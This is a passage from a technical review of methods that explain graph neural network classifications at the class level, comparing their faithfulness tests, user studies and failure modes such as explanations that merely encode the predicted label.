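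None of the older methods scored above 0.56. GLGExplainer produced no formula on three of the networks, ran out of memory on three others, and scored 0.22 and 0.30 on the remaining two. GnnXemplar could run GLGExplainer only by cutting out each node's neighbourhood and treating it as a separate graph, so these results are weak evidence of how well GLGExplainer works on molecules.

Rules with low recall can miss rare patterns. On WikiCS the rules miss 42 per cent of the articles that the GNN puts in a class, and on ogbn-arxiv they miss a third. Since the chosen exemplars covered 95 per cent of the training nodes, most of this loss probably occurs when the language model turns examples into rules. The coverage limit can also exclude a pattern entirely. An exemplar from an isolated group of eight nodes can cover at most eight new nodes, so the method considers it late and may stop before reaching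 it.

GnnXemplar exposed one mistake in a model. On the Questions dataset, where most users are active, inactive users mainly link to active ones, but the rule for "inactive" said that at least half of a user's neighbours are inactive. The team compared the true labels with the GNN's predictions and found that the GNN had also classified the active neighbours of inactive users as inactive. The rule therefore matched the GNN's predictions rather than the true labels. But the prompt already contained the predictions for the neighbours, so the language model only had to find a correlation between them and the prediction for the user. The rule describes a pattern in the GNN's errors, and the team's suggestion that class imbalance caused it is still a guess.

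### The user study: text or pictures

GnnXemplar asked 60 people to compare written explanations with pictures of subgraphs. All had a background in computer science or engineering and knew at least the basics of machine learning, and some worked on graphs professionally. Each person answered five questions, which showed the same class explained in both forms and asked which they preferred. To keep the content equal, GnnXemplar removed all mention of node features from the text, because a picture can't easily show hundreds of features.

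| Question | Network | Preferred text | Preferred picture | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TAGCora | 43 | 17 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | Questions | 41 | 19 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | Questions | 36 | 24 | 0.0775 |
| 4 | BA-Shapes | 42 | 18 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | BA-Shapes | 38 | 22 | 0.0259 |

Participants chose text over pictures in 200 of the 300 comparisons. Answers from the same person are not independent, so it is better to count participants. Of the 60 participants, 45 chose text more often than pictures, which is a clear preference within this group.

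It was weakest on question 3, for which the team deliberately chose a small, simple picture. The result may not hold for the whole-graph methods, because motifs in molecules are also small and chemists are used to reading them as drawings.

The study also measured only preference. Participants did not have to use an explanation to predict what the GNN would do with a new node, which would have shown whether they understood the model. They had no way to tell whether a clearly written rule was correct.

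### GRAFT: averaging attributions over ten nodes

In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) study which input features, rather than which graph structures, matter for each class of nodes. In a citation network, these features are often the words in each paper.

For each class, GRAFT starts with the node closest to the class average in the GNN's embedding space. It then repeatedly adds the node farthest from those already chosen until it has ten. This favours nodes that differ from one another, so GRAFT is more likely to include a small group of unusual nodes than GnnXemplar, which picks typical nodes from crowded regions.

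GRAFT then uses Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, on each of the ten nodes. The method increases the node's features gradually from zero to their actual values $x$ and adds up the effect of each feature on the GNN's score $f_c$ for the class:

$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2$, so two words count only if both are present. When both are 1, each gets $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5$, and together they account for the full score of 1. A feature that never affects the score gets exactly 0, however strongly it correlates with the class. This is an advantage over methods that only match the model's outputs.

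GRAFT profiles the class by averaging each feature's ten values, ignoring their signs. For most tests, it keeps the 20 features with the highest averages. A language model turns the top 15 into a sentence or two.

Averaging favours common features. If a word has an attribution of 0.9 for one node and 0 for the other nine, its average is 0.09, and a word with 0.2 for every node ranks above it. The maximum would keep the rare word at 0.9, while the median would remove it. Sahoo and Mishra compared the three by setting all but the top 20 features to zero and measuring how accurately the GNN still classified the nodes:

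| Dataset | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| CiteSeer | 0.673 | 0.358 | 0.595 |
| Wisconsin | 0.286 | 0.314 | 0.268 |

They chose the mean and describe the maximum as sensitive to outliers. But an outlier may be a node that the GNN classifies for an unusual reason. Finding such reasons barely improves the test result, because they affect few nodes, so the test will tend to favour a method of averaging that hides them.

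Dropping the signs loses information too. A word that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it, and the language model is given only the size. The formula also multiplies by $x_i$, so a word absent from a node always gets 0, even if its absence put the node in the class.

### A planted shortcut

In the most direct test of GRAFT, Sahoo and Mishra gave an artificial feature to 95 per cent of the nodes in one class and 5 per cent of all other nodes, then trained a new GNN. GRAFT ranked the feature first for that class in nine of eleven combinations of dataset and GNN type. Of the remaining two, it ranked the feature second in one and third in the other.

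A count of the most frequent features in the class would also have found the feature, as Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge. They argue that GRAFT adds evidence that the GNN uses it. This claim follows from how Integrated Gradients works, but the experiment doesn't test it. A better test would plant two equally frequent features and train the GNN to rely on only one.

The planted feature also appeared in the profiles of 29 of the 44 other classes. Sahoo and Mishra take this as evidence that the GNN relied on the feature beyond the target class. A more specific explanation is that the profiles omit the sign of each feature's effect. A few nodes in the other classes carry the feature, the search for distant nodes is likely to pick them, and strong evidence against their class then looks like importance. So a pattern found in only 5 per cent of a class can still appear in GRAFT's averaged profile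 if its effect is large enough, but the reader can't tell whether it counts for or against the class.

The remaining tests provide less information about the model. In the test that keeps only 20 features, GRAFT scored 0.793 on Cora and a simple frequency count scored 0.773. On Coauthor-CS, a network of researchers, the frequency count did slightly better, with 0.924 against 0.903. If the test keeps the features of each node's own class, as the class-averaged scores suggest, the selection itself also reveals part of the answer. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* begins with a stricter kind of local explanation, a minimal set of node features that is enough to preserve the GNN's prediction.

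Sahoo and Mishra also trained a simple classifier on GRAFT's features. It beat a classifier trained on frequent features on four of the six datasets in the main results, but only five of the ten in the full table. But this classifier predicts the true labels, not the GNN's outputs.

GRAFT's lists of 20 features were identical across five training runs for a GIN on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, a result the paper's conclusion highlights. But with only those 20 features, the GIN's accuracy was exactly 0.200 in every run, which is what it would score by assigning every node to the same one of five classes. Removing the 20 features instead did not lower its accuracy. The lists probably agree because the GIN hardly uses any features, leaving GRAFT with nothing to rank. For most other combinations of GNN and dataset, fewer than half of the features listed in either of two runs appeared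 in both. This may be because GNNs from different training runs use different features, but in that case a profile from one run can't be relied on to describe another.

Volunteers rated the accuracy of 34 of the written rules on a five-point scale, and the average for each dataset was between 4.38 and 4.79. They saw the class name, its top five features and the rule, but nothing about the GNN's behaviour, and the study included no deliberately wrong rules. Photo, a network of products, had the highest average, even though its features are anonymous numbers and the volunteers could not have known what they meant.

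## When the local explanations are themselves unfaithful

A class-level explanation made from local explanations can only be as faithful as they are. GLGExplainer's fidelity depends on PGExplainer's subgraphs, which careful tuning can improve. But a local explanation can also completely misdescribe an accurate GNN and still pass the common tests. The best evidence for this comes from self-explaining GNNs, which learn to output an explanation along with each prediction.

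### Sufficiency and necessity

Two tests check a local explanation against the model rather than against known motifs. The sufficiency test changes only the part of the graph outside the highlighted subgraph, which should leave the prediction the same. The necessity test removes or changes only the highlighted subgraph, which should change the prediction.

The tests can disagree. Take a benzene ring with two nitro groups, and an explanation that marks only one of them. Suppose one GNN answers "mutagenic" if a molecule has at least one nitro group, and another if it has at least two:

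| GNN's rule | Only the marked group kept | Only the marked group deleted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one nitro group | mutagenic | mutagenic | sufficient, not necessary |
| At least two nitro groups | non-mutagenic | non-mutagenic | necessary, not sufficient |

An explanation that marks both groups passes both tests for the "at least two" GNN. For the "at least one" GNN, removing both groups changes the prediction but removing only one does not, so whether the explanation counts as necessary depends on what the test removes.

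### Do different measures agree?

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. A strictly faithful explanation meets both conditions. Practical measures try only some changes and average their effects. For an explanation $R$ of graph $G$, the sufficiency score is

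$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\,[\,d(G, G')\,]$$

where $p_R$ is a distribution over altered graphs that keep $R$, and $d$ measures how much the GNN's class probabilities change. The necessity score has the same form, but the altered graphs keep everything outside $R$. One popular measure deletes the whole rest of the graph, another deletes random edges from it, and a third only sets its node features to zero.

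Azzolin and colleagues prove that these measures are not interchangeable, because changing $p_R$ can move the score across the full range of $d$. The proof uses a worst case in which an explanation scores perfectly on one set of alterations, while the other set consists of a single altered graph that flips the prediction. In their experiment on a synthetic dataset, one choice of alterations gave two GNNs normalised sufficiency scores of 81 and 78 out of 100, and another gave them 82 and 84. The ranking reversed, but the standard deviations were one to three points, so the reversal could be noise.

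They also show that common necessity measures don't penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. A test that deletes each marked edge with a probability of 0.3 will delete that edge 30 per cent of the time, whether the explanation has four edges or twenty. Deleting a fixed number of edges avoids this. With two deletions, the chance is 50 per cent for four edges and 10 per cent for twenty. When they enlarged one GNN's explanations from the top 30 per cent of the graph to the top 90 per cent, the older score rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

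They prove that if an ordinary GNN is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the entire graph, because deleting anything shifts the class probabilities at least slightly. That explanation is the same whatever the GNN has learned, so it is useless. The proof counts even the smallest shift in probability, and a test based only on whether the predicted class changes can accept a smaller subgraph. Still, a useful local explanation of an injective GNN always leaves out something that affects the output, and aggregation cannot recover it.

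### Self-explaining GNNs in practice

A self-explaining GNN consists of an extractor $e$, which selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$, which receives only that subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

This design seems to guarantee faithfulness, since the classifier has nothing else to work with. The 2025 study by Azzolin and colleagues tested the guarantee by combining sufficiency and necessity into one score out of 100. Here are the results for three such GNNs on BAMultiShapes and on BBBP, the molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain:

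| GNN | BAMultiShapes, accuracy (%) | BAMultiShapes, faithfulness | BBBP, accuracy (%) | BBBP, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 100 | 35 | 79 | 27 |
| GISST | 100 | 25 | 84 | 23 |
| RAGE | 96 | 33 | 82 | 33 |

A score of 35 is low for a model whose explanation is supposed to be its only input. The score is a harmonic mean of two rescaled quantities, so it does not mean that 35 per cent of the explanation is right.

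One reason is leakage. Extractors usually give every node or edge a score between 0 and 1, so an "irrelevant" node with a score of 0.2 still influences the classifier. Forcing irrelevant scores to exactly 0 raised RAGE's faithfulness from 33 to 46 on both datasets, but it lowered GSAT's faithfulness from 35 to 21 on BAMultiShapes and its accuracy from 92 to 53 per cent on another synthetic dataset.

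Even without the leaks, the prediction could depend on the rest of the graph, because the extractor processes the whole graph before it selects a subgraph. A change elsewhere in the graph can lead the extractor to select a different subgraph, which can change the prediction.

### Explanations that encode the label

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, show how far this can go. They built a dataset called RBGV, in which each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, joined at random, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and otherwise to class 0. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so they carry no information about the class. Yet the following GNN is always right:

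$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if red} \geq \text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \end{cases}$$

For a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, the extractor compares the counts and passes on the green node, which the classifier translates into class 0. The user is shown the green node as the explanation, but it is only a code for the class the extractor has already determined. Swapping the two code colours in both the extractor and the classifier gives an equally accurate GNN, so the same node can stand for opposite classes in two models.

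Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of solution is optimal for five published designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem has four conditions:

- The graph fully determines the true label.
- There is one node for each class that occurs in every graph. The authors call these nodes an anchor set.
- The extractor gives only extreme scores, one value for relevant nodes and another for irrelevant ones.
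- The explanation is never empty.

Under these conditions, some extractor and classifier achieve the lowest possible expected loss while showing only anchor nodes. The reason is easiest to see in SMGNN's loss,

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\bigl(\lambda_1\, p_u + \lambda_2\, H(p_u)\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss, $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, $n$ is the number of nodes and $H$ is entropy, which is zero for scores of 0 or 1. Take a graph with 26 red nodes, 22 blue ones and the two isolated nodes. With $\lambda_1 = 0.4$, one of the values used in the experiments, each marked node costs 0.4/50 = 0.008. Marking all the red nodes costs 0.208, while marking only the green node costs 0.008. Both allow perfect classification, so training has a reason to prefer the code. The penalty is there to keep explanations short, and a code is as short as an explanation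 can be.

The paper extends the result to larger subgraphs that need not occur in every graph. Suppose each class has its own set of uninformative subgraphs, every graph contains at least one from its class's set, and none is larger than the true explanation. Then marking these subgraphs gives a loss at least as low as marking the true explanation.

The theorem proves only that such solutions exist. Training may find a different solution, and the extractor must be powerful enough to classify the graphs by itself.

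### Teaching a GNN to hide its reasons

The paper tests whether real models can learn such codes by adding a loss that pushes the scores of chosen nodes towards 1 and all others towards 0, and switching off the usual penalties on explanations. It attacks three GNNs on four datasets: RBGV, handwritten digits converted to graphs (MNISTsp), sentences with an added comma and full stop (SST2P), and Mutagenicity (called MUTAG in the paper). On Mutagenicity, the chosen nodes were hydrogen atoms for mutagenic molecules and carbon atoms for the rest.

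The attack worked in 11 of the 12 combinations, where the explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 92 per cent. The exception was SMGNN on the sentences, which scored 59 per cent. Accuracy hardly fell. On Mutagenicity, GSAT's accuracy went from 80.6 to 79.6 per cent, even though its explanations now consisted of hydrogen or carbon atoms.

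A further experiment shows that an explanation can make sense and still omit part of what the model uses. Two corner regions of each digit image were coloured according to its label, and GNNs were then trained to highlight only the digit. The explanations looked right, with F1 scores of 99 per cent. But swapping the corner colours for those of other digits cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent for SMGNN and 3.4 per cent for GSAT. Blacking out the digit also reduced accuracy, to about 9 per cent, so the models relied on both the digit and the colours, although their explanations showed only the digit. Similarly, a nitro group in an explanation of a mutagenic molecule may be only part of what the GNN relied on.

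### Which tests catch the codes?

The attacked models provide explanations that are known to be wrong, so a good test should reject them. Azzolin and colleagues gave each test up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any of these changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain. A necessity test rejected it if any left the prediction the same. The percentages of SMGNN's explanations that each test rejected were:

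| Dataset | Delete the rest | Delete random edges in the rest | Swap the rest | Delete the explanation | EST (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 48 |
| Digits | 88 | 99 | 99 | 58 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 59 | 72 | 99 | 5 | 96 |
| Sentences | 8 | 4 | 14 | 44 | 54 |

The sufficiency tests fail on RBGV because their changes to the graph do not alter the prediction. Deleting edges does not change the number of red and blue nodes. The swap test replaces the rest of the graph with that of another graph from the same class, so the same colour still has more nodes. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and this tie still gives class 0. Necessity tests are unsuitable because the classifier really does depend on the green node, so deleting it disrupts the prediction and the node passes as necessary. An explanation can therefore pass both kinds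 of test and still be a code for the predicted class.

The authors' remedy, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph between the explanation and the full graph and takes the worst case:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr)$$

In practice, EST samples these graphs. It keeps the explanation and deletes each other node with probability one half, then deletes each remaining edge with the same probability. In the graph with three red and two blue nodes, six of the 32 ways to keep or delete those five nodes leave more blue than red. Fifty samples will almost certainly include one of the six, so EST rejects the green node.

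Codes are harder to catch in larger graphs. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, random deletion leaves about 30 red and 10 blue, and the chance that blue outnumbers red is only a few in a million per sample. This probably explains why EST caught only about half of the codes on RBGV. For GSAT on this dataset, using more samples raised the share to about 65 per cent.

A test that rejected everything would also do well in the table, so the authors trained GNNs to mark subgraphs that do contain all the relevant information. EST rejected between 1 and 7 per cent of these, while the swap test rejected between 35 and 93 per cent. They ran this check only on RBGV and the digits, so EST's false-alarm rate on molecules is unknown. They also acknowledge that EST can reject a faithful explanation merely because the altered graphs are unusual. The 96 per cent on Mutagenicity is therefore hard to interpret.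 EST also cannot detect padding, because adding irrelevant nodes to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient.

### Codes without an attacker

The authors then trained the GNNs normally, choosing settings that favour short explanations without much loss of accuracy:

| Dataset | GNN | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet nodes, for class 0 |
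| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | a single red or blue node |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | scattered atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | scattered atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |

The descriptions come from examples in single training runs. They show that codes can arise without an attack, but they don't always arise, since GSAT found the digits. GSAT's explanations on RBGV are the most deceptive because a red node for class 0 and a blue node for class 1 look sensible, but one red node doesn't show that the GNN compares two counts.

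The evidence for molecules is weaker. The paper acknowledges that nobody can judge those explanations by eye, and the high rejection rates may include false alarms.

### A class rule made of codes

Now suppose someone aggregates such explanations. Take a GNN that marks a hydrogen atom in every molecule it classifies as mutagenic and a carbon atom in every other molecule, as the attacked GNNs nearly did. GLGExplainer would form two concepts, $H$ and $C$, and 100 molecules might give this table:

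| Molecules | GNN's answer | Marked atom | Concept vector ($H$, $C$) | Formula's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | mutagenic | hydrogen | (1, 0) | mutagenic |
| 45 | non-mutagenic | carbon | (0, 1) | non-mutagenic |

The formula "mutagenic if and only if $H$" has a concept-space fidelity and a concept purity of 1.0. If the GNN misclassifies 20 of the molecules, the formula makes the same 20 errors, so it also passes the test of whether a formula follows the model or the labels. But it doesn't explain why the GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic.

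Data-grounded fidelity would expose this rule. Nearly every molecule in the dataset contains both carbon and hydrogen, so testing for the atoms themselves would make both concepts true almost everywhere, and the formula could not separate the classes. This check catches such a rule only if the marked subgraphs are unrelated to the class. If the extractor marked fused rings to signal "mutagenic", the rule could score well even on grounded tests, because fused rings occur more often in mutagenic molecules.

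This toy case is inferred from the 2026 paper, which does not aggregate its explanations. The theorem covers only models whose extractor and classifier are trained together. PGExplainer explains a GNN that was trained beforehand, without learning to decode PGExplainer's subgraphs.

### Explainers applied to a finished model

Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, show why this difference matters. A popular principle for local explainers, the graph information bottleneck, asks for a subgraph $G'$ that carries little information about the input $G$ but much about the label $Y$:

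$$\min_{G'} \; I(G, G') + \alpha H(Y \mid G')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Huang and colleagues prove that whenever the input determines the label, an explanation that only signals the label can be optimal. For example, an explainer could return a single carbon–carbon bond for each mutagenic molecule and a single carbon–hydrogen bond for every other molecule. These explanations would score well under the formula because the type of bond reveals the label and nothing else about the molecule.

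GNNExplainer and PGExplainer avoid this in practice because they replace $H(Y \mid G')$ with a loss that compares the trained GNN's prediction on the subgraph with $Y$. The carbon–carbon bond would then have a high loss unless the GNN classified it as mutagenic. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work adopted this loss because it was easier to compute, not because it prevents signalling.

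GLGExplainer partly undoes this protection. Its embedder and logic network are trained to predict the GNN's answer from the subgraphs, so they can learn to use any regular difference between the classes as a code. PGExplainer's training does not reward creating such a code, but PGExplainer can produce one by accident, as it seems to have done with the grid borders that GLGExplainer used as evidence for class 1. A formula built from PGExplainer's explanations is therefore unlikely to consist entirely of codes, but there is a realistic risk that a few of its clauses do.

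Huang and colleagues also identify a limit of PGExplainer unrelated to signalling. It can't coordinate choices between distant parts of a graph, because the weight it gives an edge depends only on that edge's surroundings. Suppose a molecule has a nitro group at one end and an amine group at the other, and either is enough for the class. The shortest good explanation marks one group and omits the other, which requires that coordination. The proof assumes that background edges are random and motifs are far apart.

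Combining several PGExplainer-style networks raised the average AUC on MUTAG from 0.843 to 0.915. This AUC measures agreement with known motifs, as in the original tests of PGExplainer, so the increase doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful to the GNN.

### Training the class-level explanation into the model

Another response is to skip local explanations and make the class-level explanation part of the GNN. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, do this with a model called GraphOracle. It first collects subgraphs from the training graphs by short random walks that start at well-connected nodes. A GNN then computes one vector for each whole graph, $z_G$, and one for each subgraph, $z_S$, and measures how close they are:

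$$\psi(G, S) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z_G - z_S\|^2\right)$$

These similarities are the only input to the final layers, which predict the class. The weights of the last layer rank the subgraphs for each class, and the top-ranked ones form the explanation. An entropy penalty favours subgraphs that the model assigns clearly to one class.

Liu and colleagues compared GraphOracle with ProtGNN and PGIB, two earlier self-explaining GNNs that learn prototypes for each class. They masked the most important quarter of the subgraphs or prototypes, then kept only that quarter, and measured how far the average probability of the true class fell. On Mutagenicity, the drops in percentage points were:

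| Model | Top quarter masked | Only the top quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| GraphOracle | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| PGIB | 1.7 | 14.4 |
| ProtGNN | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Masking ProtGNN's most important prototypes made no difference, so building a class-level explanation into a model does not ensure that the model relies on it. GraphOracle does rely on the similarities it ranks highest, but its accuracy on this dataset was 76 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for an ordinary GIN.

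But the mask removes numbers from the list of similarities and leaves the molecule unchanged. The GNN has already processed the whole molecule by then, so the similarities can encode the class just as the green node did. Suppose the GNN places every mutagenic molecule at (3, 0) and every other molecule at (0, 3), for reasons we don't know. If it also happens to place a methyl group, CH3, at (3, 0), the group's similarity is 1 for mutagenic molecules and $e^{-9} \approx 0.0001$ for the others. The final layers can classify perfectly from this number alone, and masking it would ruin the predictions. The methyl group would look like a faithful explanation of mutagenicity even if it were equally common in both classes.

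A graph can have high similarity to a subgraph it does not contain. GraphOracle adds up the node vectors to get a graph's vector, so a large molecule that contains a methyl group may be farther from the methyl group's vector than a small molecule without one.

Another weakness of the ranking is that it uses the weights of the last layer, although the model normally has two such layers and the first can mix the similarities to all the subgraphs. The training objective does not keep each hidden unit tied to the subgraph with the same number.

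GraphOracle avoids the errors of a separate local explainer, but its design doesn't rule out encoding the label. The theorem by Azzolin and colleagues doesn't cover it, so whether it learns such codes in practice is an open question. On the small MUTAG set, its top subgraph for mutagenic molecules contained a nitro group. This is encouraging, but the digits with coloured corners show that a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence of faithfulness.

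A better test would delete the top subgraphs from real molecules and rerun the entire model, then keep those subgraphs and delete other parts at random, as EST does. Liu and colleagues avoided editing the graphs because finding a subgraph inside a larger graph is computationally hard in general. But it is often feasible for subgraphs of about ten atoms, and Geng and colleagues ran such searches on thousands of molecules to compute data-grounded fidelity.

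## Where information is lost between one graph and the class rule

An error in a local explanation can make a class rule wrong, and so can an error in any later step. Most methods follow roughly the same six steps. They extract the part of each input that matters, keep what passes a threshold, group similar parts, pool the groups found in one graph into a single description, fit a rule, and ground the rule in something a person can read. The table lists the main way each step can go wrong. TreeX has two rows because *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* describes a revised version that replaces the weighted concepts with weighted logical rules. A dash means the method doesn't have that step or loses little information at it.

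| Method | Extraction | Threshold | Grouping | Pooling | Rule fitting | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | LORE's rule misses the reason | filter removes useful rules | compares rows covered, not meaning | – | merged rules reach unexplained rows | – |
| GLGExplainer | PGExplainer omits or distorts a motif | cutoff clips a motif | different motifs share a prototype | repeated motifs count once | unseen combinations get no clause | one picture for a mixed cluster |
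| GraphTrail | whole neighbourhoods only | useful trees miss the top $k$ | none, so variants stay separate | – | formula ignores counts and small groups | picture is invalid or fits other trees |
| LogicXGNN | whole neighbourhoods only | vectors become 0s and 1s | different atoms share a predicate | one matching node is enough | omits graphs the GNN got wrong | conditions only approximate a predicate |
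| TreeX (original) | – | edges outside the shared core vanish | rare subgraphs join common clusters | – | each rule learns only its own class | one picture per concept |
| TreeX (revised) | – | edges with little support vanish | rare subgraphs join common clusters | counts level off | ranks concepts one at a time | picture has the commonest shape |
| GnnXemplar | uses only the GNN's embeddings | stops at 95 per cent coverage | one node stands for unlike ones | – | rule may use a mere correlate | English may differ from the code |
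| GRAFT | ten nodes per class | keeps only the top features | – | average hides rare features and signs | – | sentence may overstate the list |

It is often hard to tell which step caused a failure. When Liu and colleagues ran GLGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, it failed to recover the house and cycle motifs, which they attributed mostly to the local explanations. But they had also set the number of prototypes to the number of classes. With only two prototypes for two motifs, none was left for background fragments that PGExplainer marked by mistake, so the grouping may also have contributed to the failure.

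The threshold gets little attention in most papers, but it can matter a lot. Proszewska and Siddharth tested this on XGKN, their own model, which compares each node's neighbourhood with small learned graphs. Raising the threshold by 0.1 lowered the overlap between its local explanations and the true motifs from 0.50 to 0.38 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.31 to 0.20 on BAMultiShapes. Some drop was likely, since they had chosen the original threshold to maximise this overlap. They report no statistically significant differences, but their means and standard deviations over ten splits give a t-value of about 3.1 in both cases, which would normally be significant.

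### The ceiling on fidelity

As GLGExplainer's truth table showed, a formula must give the same answer for every graph with the same concept vector, even where the GNN does not. Let $n_{v,c}$ be the number of graphs with concept vector $v$ that the GNN puts in class $c$, and let $N$ be the total number of graphs. The best a formula can do is to choose the GNN's most frequent answer for each vector, so

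$$\text{fidelity} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \max_c\, n_{v,c}$$

Take 100 graphs that contain only a house (class 0) and 100 that contain a house and a grid (class 1), and suppose the GNN classifies all 200 correctly. The local explainer always marks the house but drops the grid in 40 of the class 1 graphs:

- The vector "house, no grid" now covers 140 graphs, 100 from class 0 and 40 from class 1.
- The vector "house and grid" covers the other 60, all from class 1.

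The best rule is "class 1 if there is a grid". It matches the GNN on 100 + 60 = 160 of the 200 graphs, a fidelity of 0.80. A longer formula or a better rule learner would not help, because the other 40 graphs look exactly like house-only graphs when the rule learner receives them.

Merging vectors in a later step can't raise the ceiling, because the largest class in a merged group has at most as many graphs as the largest classes of the separate groups combined. Comparing the ceiling before and after each step is therefore a simple diagnostic. If it is 0.95 before max-pooling and 0.80 after, pooling has removed information that the formula needed.

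A high ceiling is much weaker evidence. If every graph has its own concept vector, the ceiling is 1.0 whatever the concepts mean, and methods with thousands of concepts come close to giving every graph its own vector. One can partly correct for this by finding the most frequent answer for each vector on one set of graphs and counting the matches on another. The ceiling can also rise when the local explanations get worse. If the explainer had marked only the border of the grid in those 40 graphs, the border would have become a separate concept that occurs only in class 1, and the ceiling would have been 1.0.

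The ceiling applies to concept vectors, so grounding can sometimes get around it. The 40 graphs still contain their grids, so the rule "class 1 if there is a grid" matches all 200 when tested on the graphs themselves. This works only if fitting produced the correct rule. With 30 house-only graphs instead of 100, the vector "house, no grid" covers 30 graphs from class 0 and 40 from class 1, so class 1 is the best prediction for it. The fitted rule then puts everything in class 1 and matches 100 of 130 graphs. Testing it on the real graphs gives the same result because the rule doesn't depend on the grid.

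### Absence

Even a perfect local explainer leaves some information out. Suppose a GNN has learned the BAMultiShapes rule exactly and puts a house-only graph in class 0. The prediction would change if the graph also had a grid or a wheel, so the reason for class 0 is that both are missing. A local explanation can't show this because it can only highlight something that is in the graph. Deleting parts of the graph doesn't reveal it either, because the graph stays in class 0 even without the house, so no part of it is necessary for the prediction.

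A class-level rule can express absence with "not", as in "house and not grid and not wheel", but the meaning of "not grid" depends on the method. In GLGExplainer's concept vectors, it means that the embedder assigned nothing PGExplainer marked to the grid concept. The 40 graphs with a dropped grid would satisfy it, although each contains a grid. GraphTrail and LogicXGNN search the whole graph for their concepts, so "not" means the concept is actually absent, at least until they replace the concepts with pictures or conditions.

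The revised TreeX explicitly selects negated concepts for each class. It finds concepts that are more frequent outside the class than inside it, and passes their absence to the rule learner as a possible condition. This ranking considers each concept separately, which is poorly suited to BAMultiShapes. Suppose class 1 is split evenly between the three pairs of motifs, and class 0 between graphs with no motif, a house, a grid or a wheel. A wheel then occurs in 67 per cent of class 1 and 25 per cent of class 0, so its absence ranks near the bottom for class 1, even though the clause "house and grid and not wheel" needs it. The method can still find this clause if it keeps enough concepts. It may have done so, since the *Model-Level GNN Explanations* paper reports that the rules handle graphs with all three motifs correctly.

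The revised TreeX also represents the absence of a concept by reversing the sign of the concept's vector, and adds the result to the graph's description. This may help reproduce the GNN's output, but it doesn't correspond to anything the GNN computes, because the GNN adds nothing for a missing motif.

### Counting

Suppose a GNN predicts "mutagenic" if and only if a molecule has at least two nitro groups, and a dataset has 50 molecules with one group and 30 with two. If the concept vector records only that a nitro group is present, all 80 molecules have the same vector, so a class rule based on it must give them all the same prediction. The rule can therefore agree with the GNN on at most 50 of the 80 molecules (0.63), even if the local explainer marked every nitro group correctly.

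In GraphTrail, this loss is deliberate. Symbolic regression could use the counts in sums or products, but Armgaan and colleagues allowed only logical operators because they considered arithmetic on computation trees meaningless to a reader.

The revised TreeX replaces the count $M$ of a concept with a soft measure of presence,

$$x = 1 - e^{-M/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is at most 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, one occurrence gives 0.86, two give 0.98 and three give 0.998, so the difference between two and three almost disappears. $M$ may not be the number of motifs either, because TreeX first clusters similar nodes within each graph and counts the clusters. Three nitro groups in similar surroundings could end up in one cluster and count once. The original version, which counts trees, avoids this loss.

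Some rules can count how often a substructure occurs. Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *EDGE*, explained GNNs with description logic, a formal language for defining classes of things, which can express conditions such as "has at least two nitro groups". They stored the MUTAG data as a single network in which each molecule is a node, and trained two rule learners on the GNN's predictions. The rules from the better learner, EvoLearner, matched the GNN on 69.4 per cent of molecules and the true labels on 71.8 per cent, so they repeated fewer than half of the GNN's errors.

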